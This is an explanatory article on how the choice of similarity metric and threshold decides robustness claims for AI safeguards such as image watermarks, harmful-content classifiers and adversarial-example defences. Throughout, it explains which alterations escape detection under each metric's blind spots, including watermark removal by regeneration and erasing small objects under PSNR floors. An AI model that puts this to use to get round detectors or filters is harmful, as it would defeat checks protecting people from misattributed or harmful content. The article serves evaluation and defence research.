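# How the choice of similarity metric decides robustness claims for AI safeguards

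## What does a robustness claim for a safeguard say?

Developers of AI systems rely on safeguards such as detectors that pick out machine-made images, filters that flag harmful text, and image classifiers hardened against doctored inputs. People who want to get past a safeguard often alter an item and try again. A developer who calls the safeguard robust means that it still works after the alteration, as long as the altered item is still "the same content".

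Evaluators have to define that proviso before they can test it. A compressed photograph, the same photograph rotated by a few degrees, and a new picture of the same dog in the same pose all count as the same content for some purposes but not for others. To decide what counts as the same, evaluators choose a similarity metric, which is a function that scores how alike two items are, and a threshold, which is the score beyond which they stop counting a changed item as the same content. An unchanged safeguard that passed can fail if they choose a different metric or threshold.

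### Three kinds of safeguard

A watermark is a signal that software hides in a picture, recording or text so that a detector can find it later. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's system for images. One neural network, the encoder, changes the pixels of a finished image too slightly for people to notice. Another, the decoder, reports whether the mark is present. By October 2025 Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames. A year later the company opened to everyone a website that detects marks in files from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, according to *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026).

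A content classifier sorts material into harmful and harmless. Iris Content Guard, from the company Reflection, scores a conversation between a person and an AI assistant from 0 to 1 on each of 14 categories of harm. Each team chooses the score at which an item goes to a human reviewer (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026, *Iris Content Guard*).

Defences against adversarial examples protect a classifier from inputs designed to make it err. In the standard case, an attacker slightly changes the pixel values of a photograph so that the classifier mislabels it but a person notices nothing. One common defence is to train the classifier on such images. Madry and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits in this way, and Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, called it the state of the art for its data set. Despite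 many attempts, nobody had refuted its robustness to changes of at most 0.3 to any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Such a limit on the numerical size of a change is called a norm bound.

### The five parts of a claim

A robustness claim for any of these safeguards has five parts: an original item, a similarity metric, a threshold, a search for the worst permitted change, and a test of whether the safeguard still works. They fit into one formula:

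$$R(\varepsilon)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\min_{x':\,d(x,x')\le\varepsilon}s(x')\Big]$$

The original item is $x$, for instance a watermarked photograph, and $x'$ is a changed version of it. The similarity metric $d$ is expressed here as a distance, which is zero for identical items and grows as they become less similar. A changed version counts as the same content if $d(x,x')\le\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the threshold. The value of $s(x')$ is 1 if the safeguard works on $x'$ and 0 if it fails. The minimum reflects that the attacker can choose any version within the threshold, so a single failure gives the item a score of 0. $\mathbb{E}$ averages these scores over the items in the test. $R(\varepsilon)$ is therefore the share of items for which the safeguard works on every permitted version.

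Carlini, Athalye and colleagues state the same expression in reverse in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), as the largest error an attacker can cause within the threshold. Watermark researchers have adopted this form. In *Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks* (2026), removal succeeds when the detector finds no mark and the distance between the changed image and the marked one is at most $\varepsilon$.

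Watermarking does involve a second distance, though, which is easy to confuse with the first. Gowal and colleagues use $\varepsilon$ to limit how far the encoder may move an image when it adds the mark, so that the mark stays invisible. This $\varepsilon$ does not measure how much an attacker may change the image. The developers listed by hand the alterations that the mark must survive, and human raters judged whether each one preserves the content.

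The minimum is the hard part to measure. Carlini and colleagues compare a system that never fails with one that fails once in a billion tries. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the difference, whereas an attacker searches for the failure. Evaluators cannot check every $x'$ either. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) explains that in practice they run several strong attacks and count an item as safe if all of them fail. The published robustness figure is therefore an upper bound on the true one. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) points out that a high figure may come from a strong defence or a weak attack, and that the usual benchmark cannot distinguish the two.

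Some claims use an average rather than the minimum. Gowal and colleagues average over everyday alterations such as compression and cropping, and treat deliberate attacks as a separate security problem. Their "worst" setting applies each alteration at its most severe strength, without searching for the worst case. They warn that a neural network may handle a small rotation less well than a quarter turn.

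### An invented example

Suppose a developer tests a watermark against three changes to a photograph of a dog (all figures here are invented). PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) is a similarity score in decibels that falls as the pixel values of two images differ more, so a threshold on it sets a minimum. Regeneration re-creates the picture with a generative model so that it looks much like the original. Here the new picture shows the same dog, but enough details differ that a viewer takes it for a different photograph.

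| Change | PSNR | Images in which the detector finds the mark | Permitted if PSNR must be at least 30 dB | Permitted if a viewer must recognise the same photograph | Permitted if any equally good picture of the subject will do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | 34 dB | 98% | yes | yes | yes |
| Rotation | 14 dB | 10% | no | yes | yes |
| Regeneration | 22 dB | 5% | no | no | yes |
| Worst-case rate | | | 98% | 10% | 5% |

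The last row assumes that every mark that survives regeneration also survives rotation, and that every mark that survives rotation also survives compression. Without that assumption, the worst-case rate could be lower, because some marks that survive regeneration could fail under rotation or compression.

The developer can therefore truthfully report 98%, 10% or 5%. No PSNR floor matches the viewer's judgement, because PSNR ranks the rotation as a bigger change than the regenerated picture, the opposite of the viewer's ranking. Any floor low enough to admit the rotation, at 14 dB, also admits the regenerated picture, at 22 dB. As the floor drops from 30 dB, the rate goes straight from 98% to 5%.

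### Four meanings of "the same content"

The choice of metric depends on what ought to stay the same. Evaluators answer that question in at least four ways, and they do not always state which answer they are using.

The strictest meaning of sameness is that people see no difference, but whether they see one depends on how they compare the images. When the SynthID team checks its own watermark, its members view the marked and unmarked images side by side and zoom in. The goal is for their accuracy at telling the two apart to be within ten percentage points of chance. Outside raters see only one version and report any flaws they find. An alteration can pass the outside raters' check and still fail the team's. Norm bounds are a rough substitute for this meaning of sameness. A common one for small colour photographs is 8/255, which lets an attacker move each colour value by at most 8 steps on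 a scale of 255. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes the set of images within such a bound as a threat model, "not a complete theory of perceptual similarity".

A looser standard allows any change that keeps the label the same, so a picture of a 7 must still show a 7. Gilmer and colleagues used this standard to test the digit classifier that had held up against changes of 0.3. They altered background pixels as much as they liked without changing the digit itself. People can still read the digits at a glance, but the attack succeeded on every one, for a robustness of 0%. Both findings about the classifier are correct because they measure robustness to different kinds of change.

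Preserving an input's meaning requires more than preserving its label. Portraits of two different people share the label "person", but one can't substitute for the other, so Gilmer and colleagues define a content-preserving change to a portrait as one that leaves the particular person recognisable. With text, a paraphrase can replace most of the words and keep the message. *Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if it evades the detector and preserves the content, since anyone can evade a detector by discarding the text.

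The input must also serve the attacker's purpose. In an example from Gilmer and colleagues, someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match needs to get past a filter that matches videos. The viewers know what they are watching and will put up with odd cropping or a wide border as long as they can follow the fight. A malicious program must still do its damage, whatever its code looks like. Spammers often compose an image from scratch, with no original to preserve, and can use any image that delivers the advertisement.

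This last case fits the formula poorly, because there is no $x$ to measure a distance from. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the same is true of safeguards against harmful output from language models. A norm bound made sense for image classifiers, because if an image of a cat is changed into an image of a dog, the answer "dog" is correct and there has been no attack. A harmful answer from a language model is a failure whatever the request looked like, so they see no meaningful bound on the request. An evaluator can still define a set of permitted inputs and search it for the worst one, but whether an input belongs to the set then depends on a judgement about its content rather than its distance from a starting point.

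In the invented example, the 30 dB floor stands in for "no visible difference", and the viewer's recognition stands in for "same meaning". The loosest rule stands in for the picture's value to somebody who only wants an unmarked photograph of that dog. A rule that required only the label "dog" would also permit all three changes, and the rate would be 5%.

### Threat model and budget

Similarity is only one of the limits on an attacker. Carlini and colleagues describe a threat model in terms of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. A white-box attacker knows everything about the safeguard, including its internal parameters, while a black-box attacker can at most submit items and observe the results. For image classifiers, the established threat model is still a white-box attacker limited by a norm bound, and *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026)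 adopts it and describes it as established.

The budget is every limit that an evaluation places on the attack: the metric and threshold, the number of queries, the computing power and the attacker's knowledge of the safeguard. For text watermarks, *Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units* counts effort in model calls, candidate changes or optimisation steps, depending on the attack, and shows how success rises as more effort is allowed. For SynthID, Gowal and colleagues aimed to make black-box attacks too expensive to run at scale, and name a cap on the rate of queries as one way to help. Anyone with a suitable account can now submit files to the public detector, so a robustness figure for SynthID means little unless it comes with the number of queries allowed.

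Watermark developers can also specify the limits before they build anything. In *Made to Measure* (2026), a request for a watermark lists the attacks it must withstand, each with its own settings, along with the tolerable rate of false alarms, the minimum image quality and the longest acceptable delay. The quality requirement applies to the watermark. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), a survey, also defines robustness only against a class of attacks fixed in advance, all of which keep the image useful to a viewer.

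So only an attack within the stated limits refutes a claim. Carlini and colleagues imagine a defence whose designers claim it resists changes of size 1.5 or less under one norm. A critic who fools it with changes that are small under a different norm has learned something useful, possibly that the defence offers little protection in practice, but has not refuted the designers' claim.

### Robust accuracy and detection rate

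The test at the end of the formula takes two common forms. For classifiers under adversarial attack, it is robust accuracy, the share of items the classifier still labels correctly after the strongest attack tried within the budget. If a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 untouched images correctly and permitted changes fool it on 400 of those, it still gets 500 right, so its robust accuracy is 50%.

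That figure applies to only one threshold. Scionis and colleagues plot robust accuracy against the threshold $\varepsilon$ and find that the curves of different defences fall at different speeds and can cross, so the better defence at one threshold may be the worse one at another. They took models from RobustBench, a public ranking that uses a fixed threshold for each norm, and varied the threshold without changing the metric. On one standard set of small images, 17 defences moved by five or more places in the ranking, and on a larger set all ten models moved by at least two.

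Detectors and content classifiers need a different measure, because a detector that flags everything catches every genuine case. Evaluators therefore fix the false positive rate, the share of innocent items wrongly flagged, and report the share of genuine cases the safeguard catches at that setting. Ovalle and colleagues compared Iris Content Guard with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose language model, on harmful requests. The two were almost level on F1, a score that combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of flags that are correct, at 88.8% and 88.5%. But when each could flag at most 5% of safe requests, Iris caught 78.6% of the harmful ones and DeepSeek 46.6%. DeepSeek's scores cluster near 0 and 1, so a cut-off high enough to avoid flagging safe requests also misses many harmful ones. The comparison didn't include attacks, so a robustness claim would require repeating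 the measurement on altered requests.

Watermark evaluations set a far lower limit on the false positive rate, since a false alarm labels a genuine photograph as machine-made. *WAVES* (2024), a benchmark for image watermarks, allows 0.1%, as do Gowal and colleagues, and the newer benchmark *WARP* (2026) allows 0.01%. For a million unmarked images, these limits allow 1,000 and 100 false alarms respectively. *WAVES* and Gowal and colleagues both reject an older summary score, the area under the curve of detection rate against false positive rate, because most of that area lies at false positive rates no operator would accept.

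The cut-off also has to stay fixed, because a deployed detector applies the same one to every file, whether someone has compressed it, rotated it or left it alone. Gowal and colleagues criticise earlier evaluations for neglecting this. An evaluator who picks a new cut-off for each kind of alteration reports detection rates that a deployed detector may be unable to match with any single cut-off.

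## How do the common similarity metrics work?

Most image metrics are full-reference, meaning they compare a changed image with an original. The oldest ones subtract the pixel values of one image from those of the other. Newer ones compare statistics of small regions, or the activations (the internal responses) that the two images produce in a neural network.

Three changes to greyscale images of 256 by 256 pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 255 (white), show how far these metrics can disagree. The first adds 8 to every pixel, which brightens the image slightly. The second takes an image of vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, with values that alternate between 100 and 150, and shifts the stripes sideways by one pixel. The result looks identical. The third changes each pixel in a 16 by 16 square by 100. The square covers 0.4% of the image, but the change may erase the only object that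 matters, such as a pedestrian far down a road.

### Pixel differences: norms, MSE and PSNR

Let $\delta_i$ be the change at pixel $i$. The four usual norms turn the list of changes into a single number:

$$\|\delta\|_0=\#\{i:\delta_i\neq0\}\qquad \|\delta\|_1=\sum_i|\delta_i|\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2}\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|$$

L0 counts the pixels that changed. It is not strictly a norm, because doubling the size of every change leaves the count the same. L1 adds up the sizes of the changes, L2 is the straight-line distance, and L-infinity is the largest change to any one pixel. The bound of 8/255 mentioned earlier is an L-infinity bound.

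Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared change over all $N$ pixels, and PSNR puts it on a logarithmic scale relative to the largest possible pixel value, $M=255$:

$$\mathrm{MSE}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\delta_i^2\qquad\qquad \mathrm{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{M^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

For the brightened picture, the MSE is $8^2=64$, so the PSNR is $10\log_{10}(65{,}025/64)$, or 30.1 dB. The table gives the values for all three changes, with L1, L2 and L-infinity on a scale where white is 1 and MSE on the 0 to 255 scale.

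| Change | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity | MSE | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 8 everywhere | 65,536 | 2,056 | 8.0 | 0.03 | 64 | 30.1 dB |
| Shift the stripes | 65,536 | 12,850 | 50.2 | 0.20 | 2,500 | 14.2 dB |
| Change the square by 100 | 256 | 100 | 6.3 | 0.39 | 39 | 32.2 dB |

For images of the same size, L2, MSE and PSNR always rank changes in the same order. Here, the altered square is the mildest change by these metrics, and the shifted stripes are by far the worst. An evaluator who requires a PSNR of at least 30 dB would accept the image with the erased pedestrian and reject one that looks identical to the original.

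Limits under the other norms permit different changes. An L0 limit of 256 pixels permits only the altered square, and an L-infinity limit of 8/255 permits only the brightening. L-infinity is the only one of the four norms under which the stripes are a smaller change than the square. But permitting the stripes requires a limit of 50/255, which would also let an attacker erase any object whose pixel values are within 50 of its background's.

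These formulas don't take into account where a pixel is or what it belongs to. Scrambling the pixels of both images in the same way would leave every score unchanged. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, objects that norms treat all pixels alike, although people rely more on some of them, such as those that form edges. Removing a few important edges can change what people see and still produce only a small distance. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, call blur a well-known example of a change that looks large but has a small L2 distance. Blurring averages neighbouring pixels, which mostly have similar values in a photograph, so each one changes only a little.

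Wang and Bovik (2009), in *Mean Squared Error*, describe the "poor performance of the MSE as a visual metric" and urge engineers to consider alternatives. MSE and PSNR are still used because they are easy to compute and convenient for optimisation.

### SSIM

The best-known alternative is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns. Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, designed it on the assumption that human vision is good at extracting the structure of objects. Because that structure does not depend on how brightly the objects are lit, SSIM separates brightness and contrast from the pattern that remains.

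The calculation slides a window of 11 by 11 pixels over both images, giving more weight to the pixels near its centre. At each position it makes three comparisons:

$$l=\frac{2\mu_x\mu_{x'}+C_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_{x'}^2+C_1}\qquad c=\frac{2\sigma_x\sigma_{x'}+C_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_{x'}^2+C_2}\qquad s=\frac{\sigma_{xx'}+C_3}{\sigma_x\sigma_{x'}+C_3}$$

The luminance term $l$ compares the average brightness $\mu$ in the two windows. The contrast term $c$ compares the standard deviations $\sigma$, which measure how much the values vary. The structure term $s$ uses the covariance $\sigma_{xx'}$ to measure whether the two windows are bright and dark in the same places. The constants keep the fractions stable in dark or flat regions. Wang and colleagues set $C_1=(0.01L)^2$, $C_2=(0.03L)^2$ and $C_3=C_2/2$, where $L$ is the range of pixel values, and call their choice of 0.01 and 0.03 "somewhat arbitrary".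 SSIM is the product $l\cdot c\cdot s$. The score for the image is the average over all window positions, and it reaches 1 only when the images are identical.

In the striped picture, every window has a mean of 125 and a standard deviation of 25 both before and after the shift, so $l$ and $c$ are both 1. But each bright stripe now lies where a dark one was, so the covariance is −625 and $s$ is −0.91. SSIM therefore scores two pictures that look the same as near opposites. Adding 8 to every pixel of the original picture instead affects only $l$, and the score is 0.998.

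The altered square barely lowers the image's SSIM score because the score is an average over all window positions. The square touches 676 of the 60,516 positions, so even if SSIM fell to its minimum of −1 at all 676, the image would still score about 0.98.

SSIM fixes some of MSE's problems. Wang and colleagues distorted a photograph of a boat in five ways, adjusting each distortion until the MSE was 210, which corresponds to a PSNR of 24.9 dB. SSIM was 0.99 for a uniform brightness change, 0.92 for stretched contrast, 0.77 for scattered black and white specks, 0.71 for blur and 0.69 for heavy JPEG compression. The blurred and compressed versions have permanently lost detail, whereas the brightness change is reversible. In another test, they started with a noisy image whose MSE was 2,500, the same as for the stripes, and altered the noise step by step while keeping the MSE constant. They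 could raise SSIM to 0.93 or lower it to −0.54.

An SSIM score also depends on choices that papers often leave out. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (2021) compares widely used implementations that differ in their design. *Understanding SSIM* (2020) notes that the original definition doesn't specify a colour space for the input, and presents realistic image pairs for which the index gives unexpected or invalid results. Wang and colleagues computed SSIM on brightness alone, so their version cannot detect a change in hue that leaves brightness unchanged. If the software stores pixel values between 0 and 1 but the evaluator leaves $L$ at 255, the constants dominate the formula, and the shifted stripes score 0.999 instead of −0.91.

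### LPIPS

Zhang and colleagues took a different route. They used networks that other researchers had trained to recognise objects, and measured how much a change in the image alters the activations inside. Their metric is called LPIPS, for learned perceptual image patch similarity:

$$d(x,x')=\sum_{l}\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\big\|w_l\odot(\hat y^{\,l}_{hw}-\hat y'^{\,l}_{hw})\big\|_2^2$$

Both images go through the network, and the software records the activations at several layers $l$. Each layer is a grid of $H_l$ by $W_l$ positions, and each position has a list of numbers, one per channel. A channel responds to one kind of feature, such as an edge in a certain direction. The software divides each list by its Euclidean length, so that only the proportions between channels matter. It then subtracts the two lists, multiplies each channel's difference by a weight $w_l$, squares the results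 and adds them up. Finally, it averages over the positions in each layer and sums the layers to get a score, which is zero when it finds no difference.

Suppose a layer has two channels, and at some position the original image produces activations of 3 and 4. Dividing each by the length of the vector (3, 4), which is 5, gives 0.6 and 0.8. If the changed image produces 4 and 3, the normalised values are 0.8 and 0.6, and the squared differences add up to 0.08 with both weights at 1. If the changed image instead produced 6 and 8, the difference would be zero, because the proportions are the same.

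The weights are optional, and setting them all to 1 makes the formula amount to cosine distance, which compares the directions of the two lists. In the usual version, Zhang and colleagues keep the network fixed and fit the weights (1,472 of them for the network VGG) to human judgements of which of two distorted patches is closer to an original. They used patches of only 64 by 64 pixels, partly to focus people on low-level appearance rather than on what the picture shows.

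Network-based distances such as LPIPS pick up blur better than SSIM does. When Zhang and colleagues looked for image pairs that were far apart by a network-based distance but close by SSIM, the pairs generally contained some blur. LPIPS still compares the two images position by position, so it is sensitive to a shift, but less so than PSNR because each position in the deeper layers covers a larger part of the image.

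### DISTS

People are least sensitive to exact position in textures. Replacing the grass in a photograph of a lawn with a different stretch of the same grass changes almost every pixel, but hardly anyone notices. In *Image Quality Assessment*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020) compared such a replacement with a JPEG-compressed copy of the original grass. People rated the new grass as better, while PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS all favoured the compressed copy.

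Ding and colleagues built DISTS (deep image structure and texture similarity) to tolerate the replacement. It uses VGG, like the common version of LPIPS, but adds the image itself as an extra layer, so that two different images can never produce identical representations. Each layer consists of feature maps, one per channel, and there are 1,475 in all. For each map, DISTS makes two comparisons in the style of SSIM:

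$$D(x,x')=1-\sum_{i,j}\left(\alpha_{ij}\,\frac{2\mu\mu'+c_1}{\mu^2+\mu'^2+c_1}+\beta_{ij}\,\frac{2\sigma_{xx'}+c_2}{\sigma^2+\sigma'^2+c_2}\right)$$

The fraction after $\alpha_{ij}$ is the texture term. It compares the average activation of map $j$ in layer $i$ in the two images, so it depends on how much of a feature each image contains and not on where the feature appears. The fraction after $\beta_{ij}$ is the structure term, which measures whether the activations rise and fall in the same places. The weights sum to 1. Ding and colleagues fitted them jointly to match human quality ratings and to bring the distance between two patches of the same texture close to zero.

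SSIM compares images in small windows, whereas DISTS averages over whole feature maps, a difference that *Locally Adaptive Structure and Texture Similarity for Image Quality Assessment* (2021) also notes. Averaging over whole maps makes DISTS tolerant of small movements, but it also means that DISTS doesn't show where an image has changed, and that a change confined to a small square barely affects the averages.

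Ding and colleagues measured each metric's tolerance of small movements using distorted photographs whose quality people had already rated. They shifted the originals sideways by 5%, or rotated them by 3 degrees, and checked whether each metric still ranked the distorted versions in the same order as people had. They assumed that people's ratings would not change, which is reasonable for such small movements, but they did not test this. A rank correlation of 1 means that the metric's order matches people's order exactly.

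| Metric | Original in place | Original shifted by 5% | Original rotated by 3 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| SSIM | 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| LPIPS | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| DISTS | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

For PSNR and SSIM, then, the small movement drowns out nearly everything else that happened to the image.

### DreamSim and CLIP similarity

An embedding describes a whole image by a single list of numbers. Two embeddings $f(x)$ and $f(x')$ are similar if they point in the same direction, and the usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

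$$\cos\big(f(x),f(x')\big)=\frac{f(x)\cdot f(x')}{\|f(x)\|\,\|f(x')\|}$$

CLIP is a network trained to place images and their captions close together in one space. CLIP similarity is the cosine between the CLIP embeddings of two images. A score near 1 means the images are alike. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, a 2024 study of how people write prompts, had participants try to reproduce a target image with an image generator and used CLIP similarity to measure how close they came.

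Captions mostly name what is in a picture, and CLIP's embeddings reflect that. *DreamSim* (Fu, Tamir and colleagues, 2023) searched image collections for the closest matches to a given image. Matches found with OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, tended to share the image's subject but differ in appearance. Matches found with LPIPS and DISTS depended mostly on low-level features such as background colour. A new picture of a similar dog can therefore score well on CLIP similarity even when a viewer would take it for a different photograph.

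Fu and colleagues designed DreamSim to fill the gap between the two. They had an image generator produce sets of three pictures from the same prompt, which shared a subject but differed in pose, viewpoint, colour or number of objects. People then chose which of two pictures was closer to the third, the reference. The researchers kept the 20,019 sets on which at least six people voted and all agreed. They joined the embeddings of three networks: CLIP, OpenCLIP and DINO, the last of which learned from images without captions. The distance between two pictures is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their joined embeddings. The researchers adjusted about 0.67% of each network's parameters on most of the sets, training the metric to place the picture people preferred at least 0.05 closer to the reference than the other one.

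Fu and colleagues removed one property of the images at a time to find out what DreamSim responds to, and counted how often its choices stayed the same. Mirroring the reference image changed the fewest choices, and removing colour, shading or structure changed more. Replacing the foreground with noise changed more choices than replacing the background. In a separate comparison, colour explained less of DreamSim's choices than of LPIPS's or DISTS's, but more than of OpenCLIP's. Fu and colleagues caution that these tests describe the metric, not human vision.

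### FID and CLIP-IQA

Some evaluations have no original image to compare with. When a generator embeds a watermark while creating an image, no unmarked version exists, so *WARP* measures the quality of such images with no-reference metrics and with the Fréchet inception distance (FID).

FID compares two whole sets of images. A recognition network called Inception turns each image into a list of activations. For each set, the evaluator computes the average list $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how the activations vary together:

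$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|_2^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

The trace, $\mathrm{Tr}$, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With only one activation, the formula would reduce to the squared difference of the averages plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. A low FID means that the two sets of images are similar as collections, but FID doesn't measure whether each image resembles its original. An attack that returned the same thousand photographs in a different order would get an FID of 0, even though nearly every photograph had been replaced by a different one. FID also depends on the number of images, and small sets tend to give higher values.

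CLIP-IQA rates an image without comparing it to the original. It computes the similarity between the image's CLIP embedding and those of two opposite captions, such as "Good photo." and "Bad photo.". If these similarities, after scaling, are $a$ and $b$, the score is $e^a/(e^a+e^b)$, which lies between 0 and 1. *WARP* uses CLIP-IQA for attacks such as rotation and cropping, where SSIM and similar metrics measure the effect on quality poorly. However, CLIP-IQA doesn't measure whether the content has changed, so a sharp photograph of a cat scores as well as the sharp photograph of a dog that it replaced.

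Several different metrics have "CLIP" in their names. CLIP similarity compares two images, CLIP-IQA rates the quality of a single image, and the CLIP Score, which *WARP* also reports, measures how well an image fits its text prompt.

### Blind spots compared

The table shows how strongly each metric reacts to five kinds of change. FID has no row because it does not score single images. For DreamSim and CLIP similarity, the entries on shifts, small rotations and texture are inferences from how the metrics work.

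| Metric | Small shift | Small rotation | Change of hue | Texture redrawn | Small object erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | strong | strong | strong | strong | weak |
| L1, L2, MSE, PSNR | strong | strong | grows with the change | strong | weak |
| L-infinity | strong at sharp edges | strong at sharp edges | grows with the change | strong | strong unless the object is faint |
| SSIM (on brightness) | strong | strong | none if brightness stays the same | strong | weak |
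| LPIPS | moderate | moderate | strong | strong | weak |
| DISTS | weak | weak | strong | weak | weak |
| DreamSim | weak | weak | moderate | weak | strong only for a main subject |
| CLIP similarity | weak | weak | weak | weak | strong only for a main subject |
| CLIP-IQA | weak | weak | only if the colours look worse | weak | weak |

The last column should worry anyone who evaluates a safeguard. Most of these metrics average over the image in some way, so changing a small detail may barely affect the score even when it changes the meaning of the picture. How well the scores match what people see, and what happens when an attacker tries to deceive the metric, are separate questions.

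### Network, resolution and reference

A threshold such as "LPIPS below 0.1" is incomplete without the name of the network. Zhang and colleagues published versions of LPIPS based on AlexNet, VGG and SqueezeNet, which have different layers, so 0.1 represents a different amount of change in each. The score also depends on the learned weights. When Ding and colleagues refitted LPIPS on a different collection of human ratings, its rank correlation with people's scores on one standard test set rose from 0.67 to 0.82.

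The resolution at which images are compared can reverse a score. Before computing SSIM on their test photographs, Wang and colleagues averaged each block of 2 by 2 pixels into one. In the striped picture, this would make every block 125 both before and after the shift, raising SSIM from −0.91 to 1 and PSNR from 14.2 dB to infinity. Ding and colleagues shrink each image until its shorter side is 256 pixels. The images in *WARP* range from 299 by 299 to 2040 by 1300 pixels, so the largest would shrink by a factor of five and lose most of its finest detail. The L2 norm also depends on resolution, because it grows with the number of pixels. Adding 8 to every pixel of a 512 by 512 image gives an L2 of 16.1, twice the earlier figure, while the PSNR stays at 30.1 dB.

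Evaluators of watermark attacks must also choose whether to compare the attacked image with the marked image the attacker started from or with the clean image, which has no mark. Suppose the mark has an MSE of 6.5, which puts the marked image 40 dB from the clean one, and an attacker adds equally strong noise that is unrelated to the mark. The result scores 40 dB against the marked image but 37 dB against the clean one, because the two errors add up to an MSE of 13. A floor of 38 dB would therefore allow the attack only if evaluators measured from the marked image. An attacker who restored the clean image exactly would score 40 dB against the marked image and infinity against the clean one, so a floor of 42 dB measured from the marked image would rule out a perfect removal.

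## How closely do the metrics follow human judgement?

An evaluator who sets a threshold on a similarity metric assumes that its scores track how similar images look to people. Researchers have tested this by showing people altered images and comparing their answers with the scores. Their results range from near-perfect agreement to none.

### Two standard tests

In a two-alternative forced choice, a person picks which of two distorted images looks closer to a reference. A metric picks the image with the smaller computed distance to the reference, and its score is the share of people who picked the same image. If four out of five people pick the first image, a metric scores 0.8 for picking it and 0.2 for picking the second. No metric can average a perfect score when people disagree. In this example, two people chosen at random would agree only 68% of the time ($0.8^2+0.2^2$).

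Zhang and colleagues saw a weakness in this test, which is that people can choose which kind of similarity to judge by, so one person may attend to colour and another to sharpness. They therefore added a same-or-different test, which measures whether a difference is just noticeable. Participants see one image for a second and, after a quarter-second gap, the other for a second. They then say whether the two were the same, a question with a correct answer. Each participant judged 160 pairs and 40 checks, of which 32 were identical pairs and 8 had heavy noise.

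To predict these answers, a metric needs a threshold below which a pair counts as the same. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) explains that moving the threshold trades one kind of error for another. The usual score, mean average precision, summarises the results over all thresholds. A metric with a high score ranks pairs in roughly the right order, from most to least easily confused, but the score doesn't show where to set the threshold.

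### BAPPS

Zhang and colleagues collected both kinds of answers in BAPPS, the Berkeley-Adobe Perceptual Patch Similarity dataset, which they used to fit and test LPIPS. It holds about 484,000 human judgements, and its distortions include traditional ones, artefacts from neural networks, and the output of real image-processing algorithms. The dataset is still in use; *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) used it as the benchmark for low-level similarity when comparing neural networks with people.

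According to the summary in *A Systematic Performance Analysis of Deep Perceptual Loss Networks* (2023), metrics built on object-recognition networks beat rule-based metrics on BAPPS and came close to human performance, even before being fitted to human answers.

The data are coarse, though. *Why Are Deep Representations Good Perceptual Quality Features?* (2018) notes that only three people judged each same-or-different pair, so a pair can have only four scores. If a fifth of all viewers would notice a change, there is about an even chance that none of the three does ($0.8^3=0.51$). *Evaluating Perceptual Distance Models by Fitting Binomial Distributions to Two-Alternative Forced Choice* (2024) points out that the triplets in the forced-choice part are random and have no ranking among them, so researchers cannot simply correlate a metric's distances with a quality score for each image.

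A metric that does well on BAPPS may still misjudge attacked images. The dataset's distortions weren't designed to fool a classifier or a metric, and the score averages over them, whereas an attacker needs only one change that the metric misjudges. BAPPS also uses small patches, which provide little evidence about changes that alter what a picture means. Testing a metric for use in robustness evaluations requires collecting human judgements of attacked images.

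### Pixel norms

In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) asked whether two images must be close in an Lp-norm to look alike, and whether being close guarantees that they do.

Two images can look alike without being close under a similarity metric. In an example from earlier work, shifting and rotating two small photographs, one of a dog and one of a horse, changed at least 3,010 of the 3,072 colour values in each. The L-infinity distance was at least 0.87 out of a possible 1, yet the results still looked much like the originals.

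To test whether closeness is sufficient, they ran three online studies, one each for L0, L2 and L-infinity, with 399 participants in all. Because images can be similar in many ways, they asked people to choose which of ten labels matched each image rather than to rate similarity. One group saw unaltered images, and another saw ordinary adversarial examples. A third saw images that the researchers had designed to mislead both people and the classifier while staying within the same norm threshold. Each participant labelled 25 images from either MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs.

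In the L0 study, changing about 4% of a digit's pixels (some 31 of 784) reduced people's correct answers to 3%. Random guessing would have given 10%, so people must mostly have seen a different digit. Sharif and colleagues stress that published attacks may still be invisible, but that the norm doesn't guarantee it. Their method detects only large failures, since two groups can both answer "dog" about photographs that look plainly different.

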